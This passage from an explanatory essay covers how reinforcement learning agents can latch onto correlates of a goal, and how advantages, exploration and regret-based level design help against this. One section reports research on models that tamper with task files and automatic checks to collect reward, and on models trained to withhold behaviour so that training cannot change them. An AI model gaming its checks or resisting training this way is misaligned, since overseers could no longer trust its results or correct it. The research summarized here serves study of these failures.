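| 70% | 98.2% | +0.040 | −0.960 |
| 90% | 99.9% | +0.006 | −0.994 |

The raw values don't change from row to row, because going right is always worth 1 with the key and 0 without it. An algorithm that trains on raw values therefore keeps pushing towards "go right in cell 6" at full strength, however well the agent already does it, and the agent has the key in nearly every visit in the batch. When the agent does go right without the key, the value of 0 produces no update. With advantages, the updates from visits with the key shrink as the policy improves, and the rare mistake of going right without the key produces a strong push against that action.

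The advantage has a weakness in the coin example, where a policy that always takes the same action gets no push from reward and so can't discover a better one. In the key example, the lack of a push also helps preserve what the agent has already learned, because a network that still uses the key variable will keep using it longer if the thousands of uninformative successes stop changing its weights.

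Suau tested the idea with PPO and with REINFORCE, an older and simpler policy gradient method, in the same three environments and again with ten seeds. Agents trained on raw values did well in the original environments but poorly in the altered ones, while agents trained on advantages did well in both. Suau also switched the key or signal variable and measured how much the action probabilities changed, and the results were consistent with this. After 100,000 steps in the T-Maze, the raw-value agent largely ignored the signal everywhere except at the start, while the advantage agent used it throughout the maze.

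In the ordinary maze, the raw-value agent ended up always taking the top path for green and the bottom path for purple, while the advantage agent kept using several of the equally short routes. This suggests a second explanation, which is that an agent that varies its routes still meets both signals in the same cells and so still needs the signal, whatever weight each sample gets. Chung and colleagues' work gives a reason to expect this difference, because it shows that low baselines make a policy repeat whatever it has just done. In their task with two actions worth 1 and 0 and a fixed baseline of −1, between 5% and 22% of runs ended on the worse action, depending on the size of the updates. Training on mostly positive raw values similarly tends to lock in early choices. Suau's experiments do not separate the effect of weighting rare samples from the effect of more varied routes, and both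 may contribute.

### Why PPO failed in the first experiments

PPO normally uses the advantage, yet it was the method that failed in the first set of experiments. Suau attributes this to a common implementation step called advantage normalization, which subtracts the batch's average advantage from each advantage and divides the result by the batch's standard deviation before each update. In the Key2Door test, PPO did well in the altered corridor only without this step.

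The agents in both papers were trained with Stable-Baselines3, and its *Source code for stable_baselines3.ppo.ppo* applies normalization separately to each small batch by default. The first paper lists the settings it changed from the defaults, and normalization isn't among them. Suau offers the explanation as a hypothesis, but the unchanged default makes it likely. The two sets of experiments also differ in other ways, such as the step cost and the visibility of the key, so the direct comparison within the second paper is better evidence.

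Normalization undoes the weighting, as a small calculation shows. Both papers used batches of 32. Suppose every sample in a batch comes from cell 6, the agent always has the key, and its policy makes the best move 90% of the time. (Real batches mix cells, but this keeps the arithmetic simple.) The agent goes right in 29 samples, each with an advantage of 0.006, and left in three, each with −0.044. The average is about 0.0013 and the standard deviation about 0.0148. After normalization, going right has an advantage of about 0.32, slightly more than the 0.305 it had when the agent was moving at random.

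If one of the 29 is replaced with a sample in which the agent goes right without the key, at −0.994, that sample dominates the standard deviation and comes out at about −5.5. This is close to the largest size any single sample can have in a batch of 32, because an extreme value also increases the standard deviation it is divided by. With normalization, the informative mistake counts about 17 times as much as a success in an ordinary batch, compared with more than 150 times as much as an ordinary success without it. Normalization also keeps all the ordinary batches, which are far more common, at full strength.

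Larger batches are another way to include rare events. Suau found that they improved PPO trained on raw values in Key2Door and Diversion but had little effect in the T-Maze. This may be because the raw-value agent's routes in the T-Maze had become almost fixed. No batch is large enough to include a situation that the policy never visits. The advantage has the same limit, since it can give a rare sample more weight only if the sample is already in the batch.

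### Beyond grid worlds

Suau and colleagues designed these environments to expose the problem, and they leave open how much it matters in more realistic ones. Suau also draws no conclusion about complex domains, and notes that using advantages does not guarantee a representation based on causes. The theorem about weighting also assumes that the program estimates action values at least partly from the rewards it collected. If the estimates came entirely from a network, that network could overlook the same variables as the policy, and the theorem would not hold in its current form.

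The effect of normalization does appear in much larger systems. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already sometimes solve. As the model approached a perfect score, normalization magnified the small remaining advantages, so their size grew during training. Without normalization, the advantages stayed small, the training reward was about the same, and the model did better on competition problems outside the training set. Qi and colleagues also point out that subtracting the average can turn a small positive advantage into a negative one, which discourages an action that did better than expected.

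On a larger set of about 40,300 problems, the growth was weaker and removing normalization helped only modestly, probably because training was still some way from finished. This agrees with the grid-world results, where the damage came after the agent had mastered the task. But Qi and colleagues measured accuracy on new problems, and ordinary overfitting to the training problems could lower that accuracy as easily as correlations created by the model's own behavior could.

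## Exploration and the actions that never get tried

Advantages and larger batches help a learner make more of rare events, but they don't help with an action that the policy never takes. Exploration means trying actions or reaching situations that the policy does not currently favour. In the coin example, the push towards the coin had strength $d \cdot q(1-q) \cdot \Delta$. Exploration raises $d$ when it takes the policy to separating situations more often, and $q(1-q)$ when it makes the policy try both courses of action there. Some methods raise only one of these factors.

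### Why a successful learner stops testing

Trying a different action usually lowers reward. Suppose the mouse gets a return of 0.9 from its usual right-hand passage and has so far got 0.5 from the left-hand one. Each further trip to the left then has a negative advantage, so training makes such trips rarer. The policy gradient has no term for what the mouse might learn by going left, such as the location of a shortcut further along. As the return from the usual route rises, the mouse also gives up more reward each time it goes left.

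A learner that did count the value of information would test for longer, but it could still stop too soon. In 1974 the economist Michael Rothschild proved that a shopkeeper who must choose between two prices, without knowing how many customers will buy at each, may settle on the worse price for good even when following the best possible strategy. Economists call this kind of choice a two-armed bandit problem, after the slot machine, and call each option an arm.

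In a simplified version, one arm always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 1 with probability 2/3 if it is a good arm and 1/3 if it is a bad arm, and 0 otherwise. The learner starts out thinking the second arm is equally likely to be good or bad. Each 1 doubles the odds that it is good and each 0 halves them, so after four more 0s than 1s the odds are 1 to 16.

The best strategy is to keep pulling the uncertain arm until losses lead wins by some number $k$, and then to take the safe arm. The switch is permanent, because the safe arm's payments carry no information about the other arm. If the learner discounts payments by $\gamma$ per pull, the gain from this strategy over always taking the safe arm is proportional to

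$$(2x)^k - x^k, \qquad x = \frac{3\left(1-\sqrt{1-\tfrac{8}{9}\gamma^2}\right)}{4\gamma}$$

Here $x$ is the average discount at the time a good arm's record first gets one loss worse, counted as zero if that never happens. For $\gamma = 0.99$, $x$ is about 0.486 and the expression is largest at $k=5$. A good arm's record tends to improve, but with probability $(1/2)^k$ its losses still lead by $k$ at some point, and the learner then abandons the better arm.

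| Discount factor | Losses must lead by | Chance of abandoning a good arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 25% |
| 0.99 | 5 | 3.1% |
| 0.999 | 8 | 0.4% |

A more patient learner makes the mistake less often, but for any discount factor below 1 the chance stays above zero.

The learner's only permanent mistake is to underrate an arm. It keeps pulling a bad arm that it overrates, so the losses eventually correct its estimate. But if a good arm has bad luck early, the learner stops pulling it and never finds out that it was good. This is called the hot stove effect, after the cat that burns itself once and then avoids cold stoves too. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that the bias remains when a learner only samples an unpromising option less often. Policy gradient methods are closer to this case, because they make a disappointing action rarer without ruling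 it out.

A learner can also lose alternatives that are just as good as the one it uses most. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to find routes through a graph of 100 nodes. A correct route earned a reward of 1 and anything else 0. To measure variety, they sampled 100 routes for each pair of endpoints and counted the different correct ones. The count kept falling after training accuracy had reached 100%, until the model gave only one route per pair. Further training lowered its accuracy on new pairs.

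Since all correct routes earned the same reward, the average update to each one's score was zero. But with raw rewards, each sampled route becomes slightly more likely, so the policy's preferences drift at random. Their distance from an even spread is a convex function of the network's scores for the options, so random changes that average zero tend to increase it. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which would stop this drift once every attempt succeeds. This loss of variety matters for concept distinctions because variety can itself force a policy to keep a concept. In the T-Maze, an agent that mixed its routes still needed the signal.

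### People who learn too simple a rule

Feedback that depends on one's own choices misleads people too. *The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018) defines a "learning trap" as a false belief that stays stable despite extensive experience. In the experiments, people saw cartoon bees and decided whether to approach each one. They lost points for approaching bees with one combination of features, such as two legs and single wings, and earned points for approaching any other bee. Avoiding a bee had no effect on the score. Some participants learned a bee's value only if they approached it, while others learned it whether or not they approached.

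Fewer than 25% of the people who had to approach a bee to learn about it discovered the two-feature rule. Most people in this group settled on a rule about a single feature, such as "avoid bees with two legs". Most people who always got feedback learned the full rule.

Slides from the Becker Friedman Institute (2025) describe the same task with packages instead of bees. Approaching the bad combination loses a point, approaching any other gains a point, and avoiding scores 0. If the four combinations are equally common, the full rule earns 0.75 points per trial on average and the one-feature rule earns 0.5. But a person who avoids every two-legged bee gains a point from each bee they approach, and can't learn from experience that two-legged bees with double wings are worth approaching.

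Those harmless two-legged bees would distinguish the simple rule from the correct one, and they appear regularly. But people who follow the simple rule never approach them, so they never see how approaching compares with avoiding. Participants who got feedback every time didn't need to vary their choices, but a reinforcement learner gets feedback only on the actions it takes.

Rich and Gureckis attribute the trap partly to selective attention: people who have stopped looking at wings can't notice that wings matter. Several interventions that should have helped did not free people from the trap, so more feedback of the same kind may not be enough. More exploration seems to help. In three studies of a similar task, reported in *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults and learned the true structure better.

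### Five ways to explore

The table sets out how the common methods bear on the two requirements. None of them can produce a situation that the environment lacks.

| Method | Does it bring the policy to separating situations? | Does it supply contrast there? |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | Only to those a few moves off the usual route | Yes, if a single move makes the difference |
| Entropy bonus | Only to those a few moves off the usual route | Yes, while the alternative costs little |
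| Higher sampling temperature, more attempts per prompt | Only if the policy's own choices can lead there | Yes, unless the alternative is very rare |
| Novelty bonus | Yes, including distant ones | For a while, if the alternative counts as new |
| Pure exploration phase | Yes, anywhere the agent can get to | Not by itself |

With random actions, the agent ignores its policy at each step with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and picks any of the $|A|$ available actions:

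$$\pi_\varepsilon(a \mid s) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\pi(a \mid s) + \frac{\varepsilon}{|A|}$$

Choosing a random action with probability $\varepsilon$ guarantees that every action in a visited situation has some chance of being tried. Wang, Shen and colleagues prove that this keeps every option in the data permanently. It works poorly when a long sequence of unusual moves is needed. With four actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a particular move that the policy would never otherwise make has a 2.5% chance, and a detour of ten such moves in a row has a chance of about one in $10^{16}$. This is why random actions were enough in the T-Maze but not in Key2Door.

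An entropy bonus rewards a policy for spreading its choices. If one option earns $\Delta$ more than the other and the bonus has weight $\tau$, the policy that maximizes reward plus bonus picks the better option with odds of $e^{\Delta/\tau}$ to 1. With $\tau = 0.01$, an option that is worse by 0.05 keeps a probability of about 0.7%, but one that is worse by 0.1 keeps only 0.005%. The bonus therefore keeps both options in the data when their rewards are close, but the worse one nearly disappears when a habit earns much more than the alternative, as running right does in CoinRun.

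Language models usually sample one word fragment, or token, at a time. Raising the sampling temperature $T$ replaces each token's probability $p$ with a value proportional to $p^{1/T}$. At $T=2$, probabilities of 99% and 1% become roughly 91% and 9%. This applies to every token, so a temperature high enough to make a rare approach likely to appear also adds mistakes elsewhere in the answer. Sampling more answers per prompt avoids those added mistakes, but if an approach has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each answer, even 64 answers include it only about 0.006% of the time.

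A novelty bonus rewards the policy for doing what it has rarely done. A common version adds $\beta / \sqrt{N(s,a)}$ to the reward, where $N(s,a)$ counts how often the agent has taken action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\beta$ scales the bonus. Unlike choosing actions at random, this can encourage a whole journey to a distant place. Suppose that $\beta = 1$ and the mouse has taken its right-hand passage 10,000 times. The bonus for going left then outweighs the right-hand passage's 0.4 advantage for about the first five trips. If the mouse finds nothing better on those trips, it goes back to the right, much like Rothschild's shopkeeper. The bonus also doesn't depend on whether a novelty matters, so an unfamiliar background may add as much reward as an unfamiliar coin position.

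### Starting each episode with exploration

Weltevrede and colleagues, whose coloured cross showed an agent learning an irrelevant feature, propose a remedy called Explore-Go. Every training episode begins with a phase in which the agent ignores the reward and looks for new places. This phase lasts a random number of steps up to a fixed maximum. The ordinary policy then takes over from wherever the agent is, and the algorithm trains only on what happens next. This data differs from ordinary training data only in its starting points, and the current policy produces all of it, so on-policy methods such as PPO can use it.

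One test of Explore-Go used Four Rooms, a grid of four connected rooms where the agent must reach a goal. The agents trained on 200 layouts and then faced 200 new ones. The new layouts combined doorways and goals in ways that no training layout did, so the agents could not have reached them in training, however much they explored. Across 20 runs, Explore-Go improved returns on the new layouts with both PPO and DQN, though with PPO it lowered returns on the training layouts. The comparison counted the exploratory steps, so agents using Explore-Go did better on the new layouts despite training on less data. The method also improved returns in unseen versions of a first-person labyrinth, where training performance was about the same with and without it.

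Simply exploring more can make an agent's value estimates less accurate, a problem Explore-Go avoids. DQN estimates an action's value by adding the immediate reward to its own estimate of what follows if the agent takes the best next action. An exploring agent often takes a different action next, so the algorithm seldom checks the estimate of what follows against a real outcome. When Weltevrede and colleagues added a small share of random moves to DQN's memory, returns on new layouts rose slightly, but so did the average error of the value estimates. Raising DQN's novelty bonus from 0.01 to 0.5 made the agent try more of the possible actions, but its estimates were no more accurate and it did worse on new layouts than Explore-Go. With Explore-Go, the policy plays on from each new place, so the value estimates there are based on what the policy actually does.

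Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that these results do not fully isolate the trade-off between wider data and accurate values. Most of their tasks also involve reaching a location, which suits a method that varies the starting location.

Such a phase raises $d$. In the level with a cave under the usual path, some episodes would start with the agent in the cave, where it can go left to the coin or go right. But the phase doesn't make the policy try both directions, and the agent may still go right every time if its habit of running right carries over to the cave.

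The handover could also remove the information that the distinction depends on. Explore-Go clears the agent's memory when the policy takes over, as if the episode had just begun. In the T-Maze, the agent would then be in the upper row with no memory of the signal, so it could not learn from reward to use the signal there. The method suits the later version of Key2Door better, since the agent can see whether it has the key.

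### What a pretrained model will try

Unlike an untrained CoinRun agent, a language model starts reinforcement learning with strong habits from pretraining on large amounts of text. It gives nearly every possible answer some probability, but many answers are so unlikely that they never appear in training. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) note in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* that PPO and GRPO make no progress if the initial model almost never samples a rewarded answer. This can happen even when the model is able to produce such answers. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found that models trained to withhold rewarded behaviour could keep reinforcement learning from changing them.

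Some training recipes strengthen the hold of pretraining by penalizing departures from the original model. Wang, Shen and colleagues work out where this leads in their route-finding task. Among options that keep any probability, the trained model's probability for option $k$ is

$$q(k) \propto q_{\text{base}}(k)\, e^{p(k)/\lambda}$$

where $q_{\text{base}}(k)$ is the original probability, $p(k)$ is the chance that the option leads to a correct route and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose one option always succeeds, the others always fail, and the original model picks the good one 0.1% of the time. With $\lambda = 0.5$, training raises its share only to about 0.7%. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the share reaches about 96%. The penalty preserves variety when the original model is good and holds learning back when it is not.

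Evidence from language models suggests that standard reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, an effect called sharpening. One test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) compared a 14-billion-parameter model before and after 200 steps of training on mathematics. First-attempt accuracy rose by 2.1 percentage points, while pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. The trained model solved none of the ten problems that the original model couldn't solve.

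This result is weak on its own, because Verma used 30 problems and pass@64 fell by only one, from 20 solved to 19. But Tuyls and colleagues found the same pattern on several mathematics benchmarks. GRPO generally raised pass@k for small $k$, but for large $k$ the trained model matched the original or did worse.

Both changes can happen at once because they concern different problems. If training raises the chance of solving a fairly easy problem from 50% to 60%, first-attempt accuracy improves, while pass@64 (the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts) stays practically 100%. If training also cuts the chance of solving a hard problem from 2% to 0.5%, first-attempt accuracy hardly changes, but pass@64 drops from 73% to 27%. Contrast also depends on the rare approaches that solve such hard problems, so a model that has lost them may have nothing to compare when a separating situation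 comes up later in training.

Verma also measured where the changes occurred by scoring 2,048 tokens of mathematical text with the model before and after training. The more uncertain the original model was about a token, the more the token's probability changed, with a rank correlation of 0.95. The most uncertain 5% of tokens accounted for half of the total change. This fits the factor $q(1-q)$, which makes reward affect a policy most where it is uncertain. Part of the correlation is arithmetic, though, since a token that already has a probability of 99.9% cannot become much more likely.

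### Getting past the pretrained habits

Sharpening is not a fixed limit of reinforcement learning. Tuyls and colleagues added a novelty bonus to GRPO, based on the language model's own internal activations. They averaged the activations over each answer to get a vector $h$, and paid a bonus of

$$\beta\, h^\top \Sigma^{-1} h, \qquad \Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_i h_i h_i^\top$$

where the sum runs over the group's answers to the same prompt, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a small constant. The bonus is large for an answer whose vector points in a direction that few of the others share. With it, the trained model no longer fell behind the original at large $k$. On problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, it solved as many with 80 attempts as the GRPO-trained model did with 256. The bonus rewards any difference in the activations, however, so it may produce ten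 ways of writing the same proof before one that pursues a different goal.

Changing the prompt can change the whole approach at once. In *Prompt Driven Exploration*, Jiang, Marangola and colleagues (2026) worked with a pretrained robot-control model that follows written instructions. When told to close the microwave, the model picked up a mug, apparently because a training task with a similar scene had involved putting a mug in the microwave. It never succeeded in the initial trials, and random variation in its movements mostly produced similar attempts. A second model then rewrote the instruction based on recordings of the failures. With "push on the microwave door until it shuts", the unchanged robot model sometimes succeeded, and PPO could reinforce those successes.

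The reward depended only on whether the door was closed, so the new wording served to produce useful attempts. During training, Jiang and colleagues gradually returned to the original instruction, and success rates became nearly perfect. PPO with ordinary action noise improved later and levelled off at a lower success rate. On three real-robot tasks, the method tripled the average success rate in under an hour. It also helped language models learn difficult coding problems faster.

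A model therefore samples a narrower range of behavior under one prompt than its weights can produce. In a situation that separates two concepts, a designer might be able to get the model to try both actions by prompting for each, as long as the reward still depends only on the result. Verma adds that much longer training, with more varied tasks and periodic resets, might expand a model's abilities, which the 200-step run could not show.

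### Hacks that never come up, and hacks that spread

The same dependence on sampling can keep unwanted behaviour out of a model. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris argue that many current models probably didn't learn certain kinds of reward hacking that reinforcement learning would have favoured, because they never tried them. If so, the absence of a hack after training is not evidence that the reward discourages it. A different prompt, more attempts or better exploration could bring it out.

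A few examples beforehand can be enough to change this. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target and an automatic check decides the reward. The model can solve the puzzle or tamper with the files that define the task and the check. A separate, exact test, not used in training, showed whether it had really solved the puzzle.

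Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models directly with GRPO. Two learned to hack, and the other six got better at the puzzle. They then repeated the experiment, but first trained the models to imitate about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model. All of these solutions had passed the automatic check, but about 1.2% of them, fewer than 200, had done so by hacking. The stronger model had sometimes cheated, without being told to, when it couldn't find an answer.

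After this imitation stage, the models still almost never hacked, but within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, several had begun to exploit the loophole. Qwen2.5-7B, which had not hacked when trained directly, reached a hacking rate of about 96%. An effect this large makes sense if the examples led the models to hack occasionally instead of practically never. In 20,000 attempts, a behaviour with a one in 100,000 chance will probably not occur at all, while one with a 1.2% chance will occur about 240 times and can earn full reward each time.

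Other results support the view that reward amplified what the models already sampled. Qwen2.5-7B almost always used the kind of hack in its examples, whereas a smaller model that had discovered hacking by itself always used a different kind. When Khalifa and colleagues varied the share of examples that hacked, keeping the total at 2,000, hacking increased more slowly in three small models with 5% than with 10% or 20%. Removing all the hacking examples kept Qwen2.5-7B's hacking near zero through the same reinforcement learning run, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, the highest rate of any remedy the researchers tried.

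Contaminated examples alone don't determine whether a model learns to hack. Llama3.1-8B hardly ever hacked even after imitating the contaminated solutions, and Khalifa and colleagues could only suggest differences in its earlier training as a reason. Their task covers only open tampering within a single answer, but the hacking spread beyond that task. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, an automatic monitor judged 3% of Qwen2.5-7B's apparently successful answers to be hacks before training and 38% afterwards, although the model had never trained on those problems with reward.

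## Designing environments that separate a concept from its correlates

An agent can explore only the situations its environment contains, and designers decide what those are. Before training, they can build a fixed set of levels that includes situations separating a concept from its correlates. Alternatively, they can have a program search for such situations while the agent learns.

### Varied layouts, constant correlates

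The first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning used fixed sets of levels. Langosco and colleagues adapted games from Procgen, a suite that generates a new layout for every level so that agents can't succeed by memorizing moves. In CoinRun, the agent practiced jumping and dodging enemies across 100,000 layouts. But the coin was always in the same place, so this training did not teach the agent to follow the coin.

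Langosco and colleagues then trained several agents, each with the coin placed randomly in a different share of levels, and counted how often each agent missed a randomly placed coin and ran on to the end. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of levels greatly reduced this failure, and larger shares reduced it further.

Moving the coin works well partly because it separates the coin from several correlates at once. In CoinRun, the policy had learned to go right, while the network that predicts returns had learned to predict high returns near the end wall. Across 950 images from the game, the predicted return was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no significant difference. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, although the predicted return peaked just before the wall. If a designer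 had suspected only the wall and added a second one halfway along each level, going right would still have earned full reward.

The degree of separation between a concept and its correlate matters too. In the maze game, the cheese was always in the top-right corner during training, and the mouse later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, and enlarged the region in steps from size 1 to size 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

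They found this somewhat surprising, since the corner no longer marked the cheese exactly. Following the proxy probably still reduced the reward very little. If the cheese lies somewhere in a 5 × 5 block, a mouse that heads for the corner ends up within a few squares of the cheese and needs only a short search. In the formula $d \cdot q(1-q) \cdot \Delta$, such mazes make $d$ large but leave $\Delta$ small.

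The keys-and-chests game has the same weakness. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open a chest and the agent lost little by picking up all of them. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory at the top of the screen. Collecting a surplus key only delays the agent. With the discount factor of 0.999 that Langosco and colleagues used, a 50-step detour reduces the value of later rewards by about 5%, so even a level full of surplus keys gives the agent little incentive to skip them, unless it runs out of time.

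More layouts would not have helped in any of these games. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) likewise gave their agents a new maze in every episode but kept the goal object's colour and shape the same throughout a training stage, so no maze could show which of the two mattered.

### How many separating levels are enough

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a small share of separating levels may achieve nothing. Their theorem concerns the usual training objective, which is to maximize average return over a fixed mixture of levels. Because training never finds an exactly optimal policy, the theorem counts a policy as near-optimal if its average return is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. Let $\alpha$ be the share of $C$-distinguishing levels in training, and scale the rewards so that the return in any level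 lies between 0 and 1. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, then some near-optimal policy pursues the proxy goal perfectly in every level.

The proof constructs this policy. In non-distinguishing levels, it does whatever is optimal for the proxy goal, which by definition is also optimal for the true goal, so it loses nothing there. In distinguishing levels, it picks one of the proxy-optimal ways of acting that lose more than $C$. It can't lose more than 1 in any level, so its average loss in training is

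$$V^R(\pi^*;\text{train}) - V^R(\pi;\text{train}) \le \alpha \cdot 1 \le \varepsilon$$

where $\pi^*$ is the policy that is optimal for the true goal in every level. If a share $\beta$ of the levels after training are distinguishing, the policy loses more than $\beta C$ on average. For example, with $\alpha = 1\%$, $\varepsilon = 2\%$ and $C = 0.5$, it loses at most 0.01 in training, but more than 0.5 if every later level is distinguishing.

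The theorem shows that the objective tolerates such a policy. Whether training finds it depends on what the network learns most easily, and nobody knows the value of $\varepsilon$ for a real training run. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore measured the effect of $\alpha$ in three grid worlds, each 13 squares wide and high:

- In "cheese in the corner", the correlate is the top-left corner.
- In "cheese on a dish", the cheese usually lies on a dish, and touching either one ends the episode. The correlate is the dish.
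- In "keys and chests", most levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and the distinguishing ones have 10 keys and 3 chests.

Agents first trained with domain randomization, a standard method that draws every batch of levels at random from the same fixed mixture. The share of distinguishing levels ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. In the corner and keys-and-chests games, agents pursued the proxy when the share was below about 10%. In the dish game, a share of 1% was enough to prevent this.

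The 10% figure is large in absolute terms. A run of 200 million steps covers roughly 1.6 million mazes if each of the 256 parallel games got a new maze in every batch. If 1% of those mazes had the cheese away from the corner, the mouse would have seen about 16,000 of them, and it still learned to go to the corner.

The comparison with CoinRun's 2% is loose, because Langosco and colleagues tested no share between zero and 2%, and CoinRun may need even less. The threshold can also depend heavily on incidental design choices, as it does in the dish game. The network receives each maze as a stack of grids, each marking the positions of one kind of object. To make the dish easier to learn, Abdel Sadek and colleagues included its grid six times and the cheese's grid once. With only one dish grid, domain randomization was fairly robust even at small shares, and extra copies made it much less robust.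 A threshold measured in one game is therefore a poor guide to the threshold in another where the correlate is more or less conspicuous.

Longer training helps a little. In the dish game with a share of 0.1%, domain randomization gradually stopped producing the proxy goal when training continued past 200 million steps. This fits the theorem, since more training should shrink $\varepsilon$. At lower shares, however, domain randomization did worse even after 1.5 billion steps than most of the adaptive methods described below did after 200 million.

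### Choosing levels by regret

Designers can raise the share of separating levels by hand only if they know which correlate to worry about. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method that can find such levels without this knowledge, though its purpose was to teach agents harder skills. Developers specify only what can vary in an environment, such as the positions of the walls and the goal, and a program chooses the settings while the agent learns.

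If such a program picks the levels where the agent does worst, it selects many that nobody can solve. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this rule in the corner game. For most training mixtures, the cheese was walled off from the mouse in about 80% of the mazes the program selected, compared with about 18% of randomly generated mazes with the cheese in the corner. The agents did badly even in ordinary mazes, probably because they hardly ever received a reward.

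Dennis and colleagues used regret instead, which compares the agent's return with the best return that any policy could get in the same level $\ell$:

$$G^R(\pi;\ell) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\ell) - V^R(\pi;\ell)$$

A level has high regret only if the agent fails where another policy would succeed. If the cheese is walled off, the best possible return is zero, so regret is zero and a program that searches for high-regret levels won't select that level.

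Two mazes are enough to show how this exposes a proxy goal. The cheese is in the corner in maze A and somewhere else in maze B. Suppose the best possible return is 1 in both, ignoring discounting. One policy always goes to the corner, while another goes to the cheese, but clumsily, and gets 0.95 in either maze.

| Policy | Return in A | Return in B | Average if 1% of mazes are B | Largest regret |
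|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the corner | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Goes to the cheese, clumsily | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Average return favours the corner policy until B makes up more than 5% of the mazes. Regret favours the cheese policy whatever the mixture.

Suppose a program, known as the adversary, picks the mazes with the highest regret. Against the corner policy, regret is 0 in A and 1 in B, so the adversary fills the next batch with B. Going to the corner then earns nothing, so any attempt that reaches the cheese has a higher return. If the mouse trains on B for so long that its return in A drops to 0.7, regret there rises to 0.3 and the adversary goes back to A. The calculation uses only returns and no information about corners, so it would work the same way if the mouse had learned to follow a dish or a wall colour.

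The resulting objective, minimax expected regret, asks for the policy whose regret is smallest under the mixture of levels $\Lambda$ that is worst for it:

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\Lambda}\, G^R(\pi;\Lambda)$$

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best value of this minimax regret objective also gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return on whatever mixture of the available levels it meets after training. If the policy can see which level it is in, then some policy is optimal in every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every mixture. Conversely, any policy that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on every mixture is a near-optimal solution to the minimax regret objective.

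The share $\alpha$ does not appear in this result because the adversary can choose distinguishing levels at any frequency. If the adversary's regret falls up to $\delta$ short of the maximum, the guarantee weakens from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon + \delta$.

### Replaying and editing levels

Calculating exact regret requires the optimal return in every level, which is usually unknown. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes this calculation as intractable in complex environments. Dennis and colleagues approximated regret by training a second agent and comparing its best attempt with the first agent's average attempt. This estimate misses proxies that both agents share, because if the cheese is moved and both still run to the corner, their returns don't differ.

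Later methods dropped the second agent and kept a store of levels instead. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) contrasts the two approaches: a learned level generator can create new levels but adapts slowly, while a store creates nothing but can change the next training level quickly. The version that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used, robust prioritized level replay, alternates at random between two kinds of step:

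1. In a scoring step, the program generates a batch of 256 new levels from the underlying mixture and has the current policy play them. It estimates the policy's regret in each one, and levels with high estimates displace those with lower ones in a store of 4,096. The policy does not train on these attempts.
2. In a replay step, the program draws levels from the store, favouring those with high regret. The policy plays them and trains with PPO, and the program updates their regret estimates.

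*Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) explains that the attempts from the scoring steps are thrown away because training on random levels would pull the policy towards doing well in typical levels and away from the minimax regret solution. If the policy trains only on replayed levels, it is a minimax regret policy once the process reaches equilibrium. Throwing away the attempts takes extra computing. In the corner and dish games, runs took about 80 minutes, compared with 40 for domain randomization.

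Replay can make a rare level much more common in training. If 0.1% of the underlying mixture has the cheese away from the corner, about one such maze appears in every four scoring batches, or about 256 in 1,000 batches. If the mouse still goes to the corner and the program has kept all of these mazes, they now make up 6% of the store, about 60 times their original share. The program also draws them more often than the other mazes because their regret is higher.

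ACCEL, a more advanced method, adds a third step. After each replay step, it makes altered copies of the levels it has just used, estimates the regret in each copy and keeps those with the highest. In the corner game, each copy gets 12 random changes, each of which adds or removes a wall or moves the mouse's starting point. A single maze with displaced cheese can therefore lead to hundreds of others with the cheese in the same spot. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) notes that both methods still depend on random sampling for the levels they start from.

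Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two estimates of regret. The first is the highest return any attempt at the level has achieved minus the current policy's average return there, which requires no knowledge of the game. The second replaces the highest past return with the true optimum, which a separate program calculates for each level. In the corner game, the program finds the shortest path to the cheese. In keys and chests, it checks 21,600 possible orders of collecting the objects. Such a program is practical only in small games, but the researchers included it to simulate better estimators than those now available.

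### What regret-based training achieved

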